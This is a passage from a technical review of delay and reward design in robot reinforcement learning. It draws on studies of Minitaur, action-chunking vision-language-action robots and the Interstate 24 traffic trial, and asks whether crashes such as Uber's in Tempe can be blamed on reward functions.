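Ramstedt and colleagues found that on their simplest task, a one-step delay made SAC, a standard algorithm, behave almost randomly when it received only the latest observation. SAC learned the task when it also received the pending commands. With a total delay of five steps, DCAC did much better than SAC, even though both received the pending commands. The researchers also replayed delays they had recorded over Wi-Fi between a computer and a flying robot. DCAC did best again, but no algorithm could control a simulated four-legged "ant".

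Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found a milder effect when they delayed actions and observations by up to 20 steps on four simulated tasks. Performance fell as delays grew, but a delay of three steps on its own left two standard algorithms close to their best. The tasks, the algorithms and the length of a step all differ between the two studies, so the number of steps alone is little guide to how much harm a delay will do. Delayed rewards did the least harm. On most tasks, performance did not drop significantly until the delay reached about 100 steps, probably because the algorithms could still trace a late reward back to its cause.

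Delays do more damage when combined with other faults. The next table gives the average scores of D4PG, one of the two algorithms, when the researchers added delays together with sensor faults, noise, repeated actions and changes to the robot's body.

| Action delay and sensing delay, each (steps) | Reward delay (steps) | Cart and pole | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
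| 0 | 0 | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| 3 | 10 | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| 6 | 20 | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| 9 | 40 | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

Each disturbance in the second row did almost no harm alone, but together they halved two of the scores and reduced the humanoid's to almost nothing. The table doesn't separate out the effect of the delays, but it makes sense that the humanoid lost the most, because it falls easily and can't wait long for a correction.

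Remembering the pending commands doesn't fully make up for the delay. In *At Human Speed* (2018), policies for six Atari games received the full list of pending actions, but their scores on five of the games still fell clearly as the delay rose from 0 to 333 milliseconds. The list shows what the policy has already decided, but not what an opponent will do before the next action takes effect. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) also reports losses that grew with the average delay in a test problem with 20 states.

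### Measuring the delay on a walking robot

The best hardware evidence comes from Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues trained it to trot and gallop with a reward of two terms:

$$r_n=(p_n-p_{n-1})\cdot \mathbf d-w\,\Delta t\,\lvert\tau_n\cdot\dot q_n\rvert.$$

The first term is the distance covered in the desired direction $\mathbf d$ during one step. The second is the mechanical energy used, calculated from the motor torques $\tau_n$ and speeds $\dot q_n$ over the time step $\Delta t$. The researchers set the weight $w$ to 0.008 in all their experiments and did not tune it. The formula has no term for smoothness, stability or delay.

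Minitaur has two computers. A microcontroller reads the sensors and drives the motors, but it is too weak to run a neural network, so it sends the readings to a second computer, which runs the policy and returns the policy's output. Tan and colleagues measured the delay by sending one motor a brief spike of power and timing how long each computer took to receive a report of the movement. The report took 3 milliseconds to reach the microcontroller and 15 to 19 milliseconds to reach the second computer. Since the policy made 150 to 200 decisions a second, it typically acted on sensor readings from two to four decisions earlier.

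They reproduced this in the simulator by storing past sensor readings with their times. The simulated policy receives a delayed reading, for example from 15 milliseconds ago. If the simulator has stored readings from 12 and 18 milliseconds ago, it uses the value halfway between them. The loop that controls each motor gets readings only 3 milliseconds old.

The simulator also needed a better motor model. Its standard model calculated the torque needed to bring a motor to its target by the end of the step. A real motor controller can use only the motor's present angle, so strong corrections that were stable in the simulator could make the real motor oscillate. Tan and colleagues instead calculated the electrical current from the voltage and the motor's speed, then looked up the torque on a curve that flattens at high currents. When the model left out this flattening, the real robot often sank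 to the ground or couldn't lift its feet, even though the same controller worked in simulation.

In the original simulator, the reward produced a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. In the improved simulator, the same reward produced a gallop, which reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot. The researchers suspect that the standard motor model had damped fast movements too heavily, in which case the simulator's inaccurate physics had also changed which gait scored highest.

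For trotting, they compared three groups of 100 policies. From each group, they took the three policies that scored best in simulation and ran each one three times on the robot. The first group trained in the original simulator. The second trained in the same simulator with random shoves of 130 to 220 newtons, intended to make the policies robust. Both groups did well in simulation and poorly on the robot. The third group trained with shoves in the improved simulator and performed about equally well in simulation and on the robot. Training with shoves evidently did not make up for the original simulator's inaccurate delay and motors.

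All three groups had the same reward, so the reward can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't separate delay from motor behaviour, because the third group received both improvements. Tan and colleagues state that policies failed on the robot if either improvement was missing, but they give no figures for each alone. Their best results on the real robot also involved varying the physics, including delays from 0 to 40 milliseconds, and all nine runs covered more than three metres without a fall. These trotting policies sensed only the body's tilt and how fast it was changing, and kept no record of past commands. Training with the delay was enough for them, as it would be for the robot that corrects a quarter of its error.

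### Buying tolerance with a different reward

Changing the reward can also make a policy tolerate delays that its simulator lacks. Yu, Liu and Turk (*Protective Policy Transfer*, 2020) trained three simulated robots without delay and tested them in another simulator with delays of 8 to 50 milliseconds. The figures are average task scores in the second simulator.

| Training | Hopper | Cheetah | Walker |
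|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 402 | 290 | 1,000 |
| Task reward, four times the bonus for staying safe | 681 | 538 | 1,339 |
| Switching between a task policy and a protective one | 1,701 | 1,402 | 1,656 |

The larger bonus alone raised the scores by 34 to 85 per cent. For the last row, the researchers trained a second policy mainly to stay safe and let the robot switch to it whenever a fall seemed likely. This method has an advantage over the others because it can adjust its switching rule in the second simulator, with two falls allowed. The protective policies kept 94 to 99 per cent of their own reward after the move to that simulator, while the task policies kept 14 to 39 per cent. The protective policies don't move the robot anywhere, and mostly keeping it upright depends little on exact timing.

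The second simulator differed from the first in its contact physics, and the tests also varied properties such as the robot's mass, so the delay was only part of the problem. A cautious reward helps against errors nobody has identified, but it lowers performance even where the simulator is accurate.

### Does a delay make the reward wrong?

The reward formula determines whether action delay carries over into the reward, as Da and colleagues assert it does. Minitaur's reward measures distance and energy, so it scores a late motion correctly, and the robot receives less reward because it moved badly. For a reward that penalises the commands themselves, with a discount factor of 0.99, applying each penalty four steps later reduces the penalties' discounted total by 4 per cent, which is unlikely to turn a good reward into a bad one.

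Delay and reward error do compound when the reward depends on where or when a command is sent. Suppose the engineer of the braking robot wants to discourage timid driving and adds 12 points for sending the first brake command within 0.4 metres of the wall. Without delay, the robot brakes at 0.375 metres, collects the bonus and stops safely. Once she adds the 80-millisecond delay to the simulator, braking at 0.495 metres avoids the collision but misses the bonus, while braking late earns 12 points and loses 10 for the collision. The best policy therefore hits the wall, even though the simulated physics is right. This is reward mismatch in the strict sense, like the bonus that kept a slipping robot on the ramp.

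That example is a derivation, and no experiment has measured such an effect on a robot. Tan and colleagues changed only the simulator, and Yu and colleagues changed only the reward when they tested a larger safety bonus. To find out whether the two errors do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, researchers would have to train four policies, using each of two rewards with and without the delay, and run them all on the same robot. Until someone does, the survey's general claim remains untested. The evidence that delay harms performance by itself is much stronger.

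### Robots that wait for a large model

The delay in Minitaur came mostly from passing messages between two small computers. In robots that run large vision-language-action models, the computation itself is slow. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 milliseconds for one pass on a fast graphics card, the same delay as in the braking example. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, still needed 321 milliseconds after other researchers had optimised it for speed. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 0.48 metres in that time.

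Because these models output chunks of many actions, a robot can stop after each chunk and wait for the next. The pauses slow the robot down and make its motion differ from the motion in the model's training data. The alternative is to compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that the robot then keeps executing actions from the old chunk until the computation finishes, and that this problem grows with larger models and faster control.

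The two chunks may also conflict. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the arm above an obstacle and the new one takes it below. Jumping from one to the other requires a violent acceleration, and averaging them can steer the arm towards the obstacle.

Real-time chunking makes each new chunk of actions continue the old one. Suppose a chunk has 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, the robot starts computing a new chunk after 25 actions, and the computation takes 6 steps. The robot will carry out the next 6 actions of the old chunk while it computes, so the method fixes the first 6 actions of the new chunk to those values. It pulls the following 19 towards the old chunk, with a strength that fades to zero, and leaves the last 25 free. The model fills in the actions that aren't fixed, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture.

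Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They ran 480 trials and added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking worked as fast and as well with the delays as without them. A version that paused between chunks got steadily slower as the delay increased. Two versions that averaged overlapping chunks made the robot shake so strongly under the added delays that its protective stop was triggered. The models had learned by imitating people and not from a reward, so no reward formula contributed to the shaking.

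Smooth motion doesn't guarantee a quick reaction. *FASTER* (2026) criticises earlier work for concentrating on smoothness and neglecting reaction time, and *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) notes that an uninterrupted stream of actions is not enough for a successful deployment. In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) calculated the worst case, in which something changes just after the camera has taken its picture. A robot that pauses to compute must finish the current computation, carry out half a second of actions and compute again, which takes 565 milliseconds on one graphics card. A robot that computes continuously needs only the two computations, which take 65 milliseconds. Real-time chunking takes 108 milliseconds because filling in a chunk requires extra computing. Something moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.85, 0.10 and 0.16 metres during these delays.

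Their own method resembles the list of pending commands. It adds the pending movements to the arm's current position and gives the model the position the arm will have when the new chunk begins. The models at first made too little use of this input, so the researchers retrained them on examples that paired one image with several later arm positions and the actions that followed. In simulation with a delay of four steps, the method succeeded 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent for simply switching chunks. In those tests it used the simulator to predict the future state, which a real robot can't do. With this method, a real arm playing table tennis against a person returned 11 of 20 serves. It returned none with pausing, simple switching or real-time chunking.

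The method predicts where the arm will be but not where the ball will be, so the model still works from an old image of everything outside the robot. The delay is also hard to estimate because, as *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) describes, it varies with network traffic and the load on the graphics card. Real-time chunking plans for the longest recent delay. If the next one is longer, the robot runs past the fixed actions before the new chunk arrives, and the new chunk may not fit the actions already taken. The Wi-Fi recording by Ramstedt and colleagues contains delays of up to a second, long enough for the braking robot to travel 1.5 metres before a new command reaches it.

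## Field deployments and accidents, and what can be blamed on the reward

Nearly all the failures described so far happened in a simulator or a laboratory, where researchers could change one thing and run the robot again. Investigators can rarely do that after an accident on a public road. They have to work from a damaged machine, some recorded data and what the company tells them about its software.

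To blame a reward for a danger, they would have to establish three facts:

- Engineers trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator.
- The reward formula is available, including its weights.
- Training again with a different reward, and no other change, removes the dangerous behaviour.

If people wrote the behaviour by hand as a fixed rule, there is no reward to blame. If the reward formula is secret, or nobody has repeated the training, the reward may be at fault but nobody can tell. Even if retraining removes the behaviour, that doesn't prove the reward was the only cause. Better simulated physics might also have removed it, as with the walking robot in the DrEureka experiments.

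### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, researchers sent about 100 Nissan Rogues into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to save fuel across the whole highway by smoothing out stop-and-go waves. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest test of its kind up to 2023. Neural networks trained in simulation adjusted each car's cruise control, with a person in the driver's seat. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently when the traffic ahead brakes, so the cars behind it don't have to stop and start.

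The simulator models a single lane of traffic rather than the whole highway. Its lead car repeats one of the real drives that the researchers recorded on a 14.5-kilometre stretch of the highway, using a car that logged its own speed and its distance to the car ahead. The car in training follows the lead car, and 24 more cars follow behind. A standard model of human driving controls those 24, with settings that make small disturbances grow into waves.

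The reward for the cars in the trial was

$$r_t = 1 - c_1 a_t^2 - c_2\,(v_t - v^*_t)^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E^i_t - c_4 I_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the car's acceleration, $v_t$ its speed and $v^*_t$ a target speed from a central server, which estimates traffic conditions further down the road. $E^i_t$ is the rate at which car $i$ burns fuel, which the formula averages over the trained car and those behind it. $I_t$ is 1 if the gap to the car ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The formula has no separate term for a collision. Jang and colleagues don't give the values of its weights.

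### Five versions of the reward

They reached this formula by trial and error, and they list what went wrong along the way, which few research groups do.

| Version | Change to the reward | Other changes | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and acceleration | – | Crashes, very large gaps |
| 2 | 1 point per step added, penalty for gaps outside the limits | Gap limits as inputs | Crashes and large gaps continue, fuel economy mostly worse |
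| 3 | Fuel use of the whole line of cars | Past speeds of the car ahead as inputs, longer horizon | No crashes, fuel economy up 20%, car keeps the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | Small penalty for the size of the gap | Target speed as an input | Reasonable gaps, fuel economy up 23% |
| 5 (deployed) | Penalty for departing from the target speed replaces the one for gap size | Network adjusts the cruise control, no longer receives the distance ahead | Reasonable gaps, fuel economy up 23% |

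According to Jang and colleagues, the cars under version 1 crashed because this avoided further penalties. All of its terms were negative, so a run that ended early lost fewer points. If ordinary driving loses 0.1 points a step, a full run of 500 steps loses 50 points and a crash after 20 steps loses only 2. The extra point per step in version 2 should have reversed this, giving the full run 450 points and the early crash 18, but the crashes continued. Perhaps the penalties sometimes totaled more than a point per step, or perhaps training had trouble finding anything better.

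Version 2 had another fault, the kind that Pan and colleagues describe as too narrow a scope. It counted only one car's fuel, though the designers cared about the whole line. Some policies saved fuel for the trained car, but the traffic as a whole used no less. Counting all the cars fixed this. The gap limits prevent the car from saving fuel in the easiest way, which is to stop on the highway and stay there, much like the simulated car that blocked the ramp.

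The crashes under version 1 are the closest this project came to a danger caused by its reward. They disappeared with version 3, but that version also gave the network new inputs and a longer horizon, so the published history doesn't show whether the reward was responsible. The crashes were easy to see in the simulator, so nobody had to put the policy on a road to discover the problem.

### What the recorded drives left out

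Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe in more detail how they trained a sister controller, which sets the car's acceleration directly and did not run in the trial. They trained it on four recorded drives with many waves and tested it on six others. During training, no other driver cut in front of the car. They added lane changes only in the tests, using a model fitted to data from the same highway. The table gives the percentage improvement in fuel economy when 4 per cent of the cars used the controller.

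| Test drive | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lane changes | 4.3 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 17.1 | 20.0 |
| With lane changes | 6.1 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 15.4 |

The average benefit falls from 11.1 to 9.2 per cent. It halves on the fifth drive but grows on the first two, so the omission seems to have been a moderate problem for performance. This test can't show whether it was also a problem for safety, because the lane-change model always places new cars at a safe distance and never simulates a driver squeezing into a gap that is too short.

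The reward makes this omission matter more because it favours large gaps, which encourage other drivers to cut in. A policy that scores well in the simulator will therefore encounter cut-ins more often on a real highway than an ordinary driver does. The formula is reasonable for a single lane, and simulating a single lane is reasonable for a driver who doesn't leave much space, so the problem comes from using the two together.

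The simulation also assumed a level road and a car that reaches the commanded acceleration instantly. The first problem listed on the first day of the trial was a delay in the cruise control.

### The layers around the policy

If a driver does cut in too close, the network is not the only thing that can respond. In Lichtlé and colleagues' controller, a fixed rule brakes at 3 m/s² whenever the gap is shorter than

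$$h_{min} = 6\left(\tfrac{34}{30}\,v + 1 - v_{lead}\right)$$

metres, where $v$ is the car's speed and $v_{lead}$ the speed of the car ahead, both in metres per second. With both at 30 m/s, the shortest permitted gap is 30 metres. If another car slips in 15 metres ahead at the same speed, the rule brakes at once, whatever the network's output. A second rule accelerates the car if the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of driving, whichever is longer.

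A network trained under such rules can learn to rely on them. To discourage this, the reward subtracts 0.6 points for every step outside the permitted range, compared with 0.18 points for braking at 3 m/s².

The cars in the trial had more protection because their network controlled only two settings on the Nissan's own cruise control, the maximum speed and a following gap of roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. The network's input showed only whether there was a car within about 80 metres, not how far away it was. The cruise control did the following and braking, so it would still have kept its distance if the network had set a high speed behind a slow truck.

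After complaints from test drivers, the engineers also limited the speed setting. They first kept it between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, then between 20 and 73 mph. If the car had averaged 40 mph, for instance, the network could choose any setting from 25 to 45 mph.

The network they had trained for congestion had another fault. When the simulated road was clear, it drove more than a quarter slower than normal traffic. They used a second network above 60 mph rather than change the reward formula until one network could handle both conditions.

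### What happened on the road

Jang and colleagues list each day's problems, none of which came from the reward. On Monday, when only five cars ran the learned controller, the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car came to a full stop. The final limits would have reduced that to 20 mph. The controller was meant to be active only when a car was heading west, but the test for direction relied on tiny changes in GPS position and failed in standing traffic. On Wednesday, with more than 80 cars running the controller, the central server was offline for about ten minutes, and on Thursday it answered slowly or not at all. They list no problems for Friday, when all 100 cars ran, and no collisions for the whole week.

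It is harder to say whether the cars smoothed the traffic. Cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway recorded about 600,000 vehicle paths each morning, but nobody can know how the traffic would have moved without the experiment. Jang and colleagues therefore compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. Those close behind varied less in speed and burned less fuel. In slower traffic on the Friday, the spread of speeds and accelerations, measured as an area, was about 16 per cent smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres.

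This result fits the idea that the controlled cars dampened the waves, but Jang and colleagues present it as preliminary. The fuel comparison is weaker evidence than it appears because fuel use was measured per unit of time, and vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly. A car at 20 m/s that burns 10 per cent less fuel per second than one at 22 m/s uses about the same amount per kilometre. The controlled cars also kept to assigned lanes, so traffic conditions may already have been different for the vehicles right behind them.

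A good result can't necessarily be credited to the reward either. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports a highway test of a controller that engineers designed by hand, with no learned reward. The variance in speed over the 1.4 kilometres behind the automated car was half that in front of it.

The trial thus meets only part of the standard for attribution. The engineers trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and the form of its reward is public, but the weights are not. There was also no dangerous behaviour to explain, and nobody tested the same cars with a policy trained on a different reward.

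### The fatal crashes in the survey

In a passage on the consequences of the sim-to-real gap, Da and colleagues make the much stronger claim that fatal crashes have happened with self-driving cars. The one source they cite is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), Waymo's report on its own self-driving cars in the Phoenix area.

That report contains no fatal crash in 6.1 million miles with a trained operator behind the wheel and 65,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Schwall and colleagues count 47 actual or simulated contacts with other road users or objects, including a pedestrian who walked into the side of a stationary car. Eighteen of these happened. In the other 29, the operator took over and a simulation indicated that the car would otherwise have made contact. None of the 47 would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening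 injuries.

Of the 18 real contacts, 14 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car. The software may still be partly at fault, since a car that brakes unexpectedly is more likely to be hit from behind. But the report covers how the cars drove, not how they were trained, so it gives no reward function to examine. It also can't support a claim about deaths.

### The crash in Tempe

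A self-driving car did kill someone in Arizona, though the survey doesn't cite the accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system hit a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

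The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 mph, the car was then about 110 metres away, and braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 28 metres. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several times as one or the other, and then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions. It then treated her as stationary, or as a vehicle or cyclist travelling along the next lane, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software still placed her only partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before the impact.

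Then a built-in delay took effect. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression, and introduced it because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If a collision was still avoidable after that second, the car braked up to its limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, without using full braking to soften the impact.

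IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the delay began about a second before the collision. A rough calculation suggests that the limit on how fast braking could build up also mattered by then. If the car had begun braking at that moment within its own limits, it would have hit her at about 38 mph, barely below the 39 mph it was doing. Without the build-up limit, braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 mph.

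The NTSB describes the emergency braking as a set of thresholds and a timer, which engineers chose. In its statement of the probable cause, the agency cites the operator, who was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also cites Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and insufficient oversight by the state of Arizona, but no reward function. (The agency looks for causes in order to prevent accidents and by law does not assign blame.) On this evidence, the crash fails the attribution test at the start, because the delay was a rule rather than learned behavior.

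The crash is still relevant to reward design. Uber's engineers had to weigh needless braking against braking too late, and they relied on a person to cover the cases where the car did too little. Someone who writes a driving reward makes the same choice by setting a penalty for each error, and can get it wrong in the same way, with or without reinforcement learning.

### A robot on a hoist

The first evidence of an accident with a humanoid robot may be a video. For example, a video of a humanoid suddenly thrashing its arms and legs while hanging from a hoist shows that the robot moved violently and whether anyone was within reach, but not which software was running.

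Someone may have switched on a walking policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Moving a leg corrects the robot's balance only when the robot is standing on the floor. In the air, the error remains, so the policy keeps sending strong commands to correct it. But a broken sensor or a badly tuned motor controller could look the same on video. Another possibility, described by Aljalbout and colleagues, is that backup routines take over when messages between a robot's computers arrive late or get lost, and cause jerky movements that the policy never commanded.

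Even if the guess about the walking policy is right, the reward isn't clearly to blame. A penalty for fast joint movements in the air, like the penalty for blocking an ambulance, would do nothing unless the simulator contained the situation, so an engineer would have to simulate the hoist first. The old reward might then be good enough, because a robot that thrashes on a hoist already loses points for effort and jerky commands. To find out, she would have to train with the hoist twice, once with the old reward and once with the new penalty added.

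### Why there is so little evidence

Companies have little reason to publish their reward functions. Even open research often leaves out part of them, as Knox and colleagues found for driving. Jang and colleagues describe the Tennessee trial in unusual detail, but nobody could retrain their policy exactly without the weights.

A safety layer that prevents an accident can also hide the fault that would have caused it. Of the 47 contacts in the Waymo data, 29 appear only because Schwall and colleagues simulated what the car would have done without the operator, so a list of actual collisions would have missed more than 60 per cent of the cases. The simulations started from the recorded positions and speeds, ran the same software version that had been on the car, and covered only a few seconds. If the simulated car crossed another road user's recorded path, the researchers used a model of human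 reactions to work out whether that person would have braked or swerved in time. The result depends on that model, but it is far more informative than having no record of the event.

The layers can also create a mismatch between the simulator and the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that laboratories often surround a real robot with protections that the simulator lacks, such as virtual walls the robot is not allowed to cross. A policy trained without such a wall may respond badly when the wall suddenly overrides a command. In that case the protection causes the misbehavior, and retraining the policy with a new reward probably wouldn't fix it.

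Official reports are rare and don't cover whether a reward was at fault. In 2019 the NTSB noted that federal guidance on automated vehicles included no way to evaluate a driving system, and that some states had begun to write their own requirements. Waymo voluntarily published the contacts its vehicles had been involved in. The NTSB did get detailed data from Uber, including a replay of what the sensors had registered, enough to reconstruct the crash almost to the tenth of a second. To attribute a learned behaviour to a reward, investigators would also have needed the training method and the reward formula, and someone would have had to retrain the policy.

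Finally, engineers catch many faulty rewards before release, as they did with the drones whose motors overheated. Accident statistics don't include these cases, which are reported only in research papers, if at all.

### Do the safeguards simply work?

A more encouraging possibility is that few accidents can be blamed on rewards because engineers test their policies, limit what they can do and have people supervise them. Two deployments suggest that these safeguards matter more than the reward formula. In Tennessee, the central server failed, cars mistook their direction and one fault called for 59 mph when a car was stationary, but the list of problems includes no crash. In Tempe, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, and a woman died. The NTSB concluded that switching them off had removed a layer of protection, and Uber later made both systems available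 again while its software was driving.

This is a good argument about whether a product is safe enough to use, because people on the road encounter the whole car, not the policy alone. If the cruise control reliably prevents collisions, it matters little to them whether the network would have caused one.

The Tennessee trial, though, was too small to give that argument much support. A generous estimate is that the learned controller drove about 25,000 kilometres, assuming 260 car-mornings of three hours each, with half of that time spent heading west at 40 mph. Even if there were no collisions in that distance, the usual 95 per cent confidence limit rules out only rates above about one per 8,000 kilometres. The sober teenagers in Knox and colleagues' comparison crash about once every 74,000 kilometres. Waymo's 6.1 million miles are much better evidence about ordinary collisions, but having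 no deaths in that distance is compatible with a rate of one every 2 million miles, and the operators contributed to that record.

The argument also depends on the layers staying in place. Uber's engineers disabled the Volvo's braking because its radar could have interfered with their own sensors, IEEE Spectrum reports. Someone who moves a policy to a machine with a different cruise control, or with none, may have an equally good reason but not know how often the old layer intervened. They could find out from a record of every intervention, which would be much easier to collect than a record of accidents.

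Such a record would also let engineers carry out the missing step of the attribution test without putting anyone at risk. They could replay the moments when a driver or the cruise control intervened, in simulation and with that protection removed, as Waymo does. They would run each moment twice, once with a policy trained on the original reward and once with a policy trained on a corrected one. If the car crashed only with the first policy, that would be good evidence that the original reward was to blame, at least for the few seconds over which such a simulation is believable.
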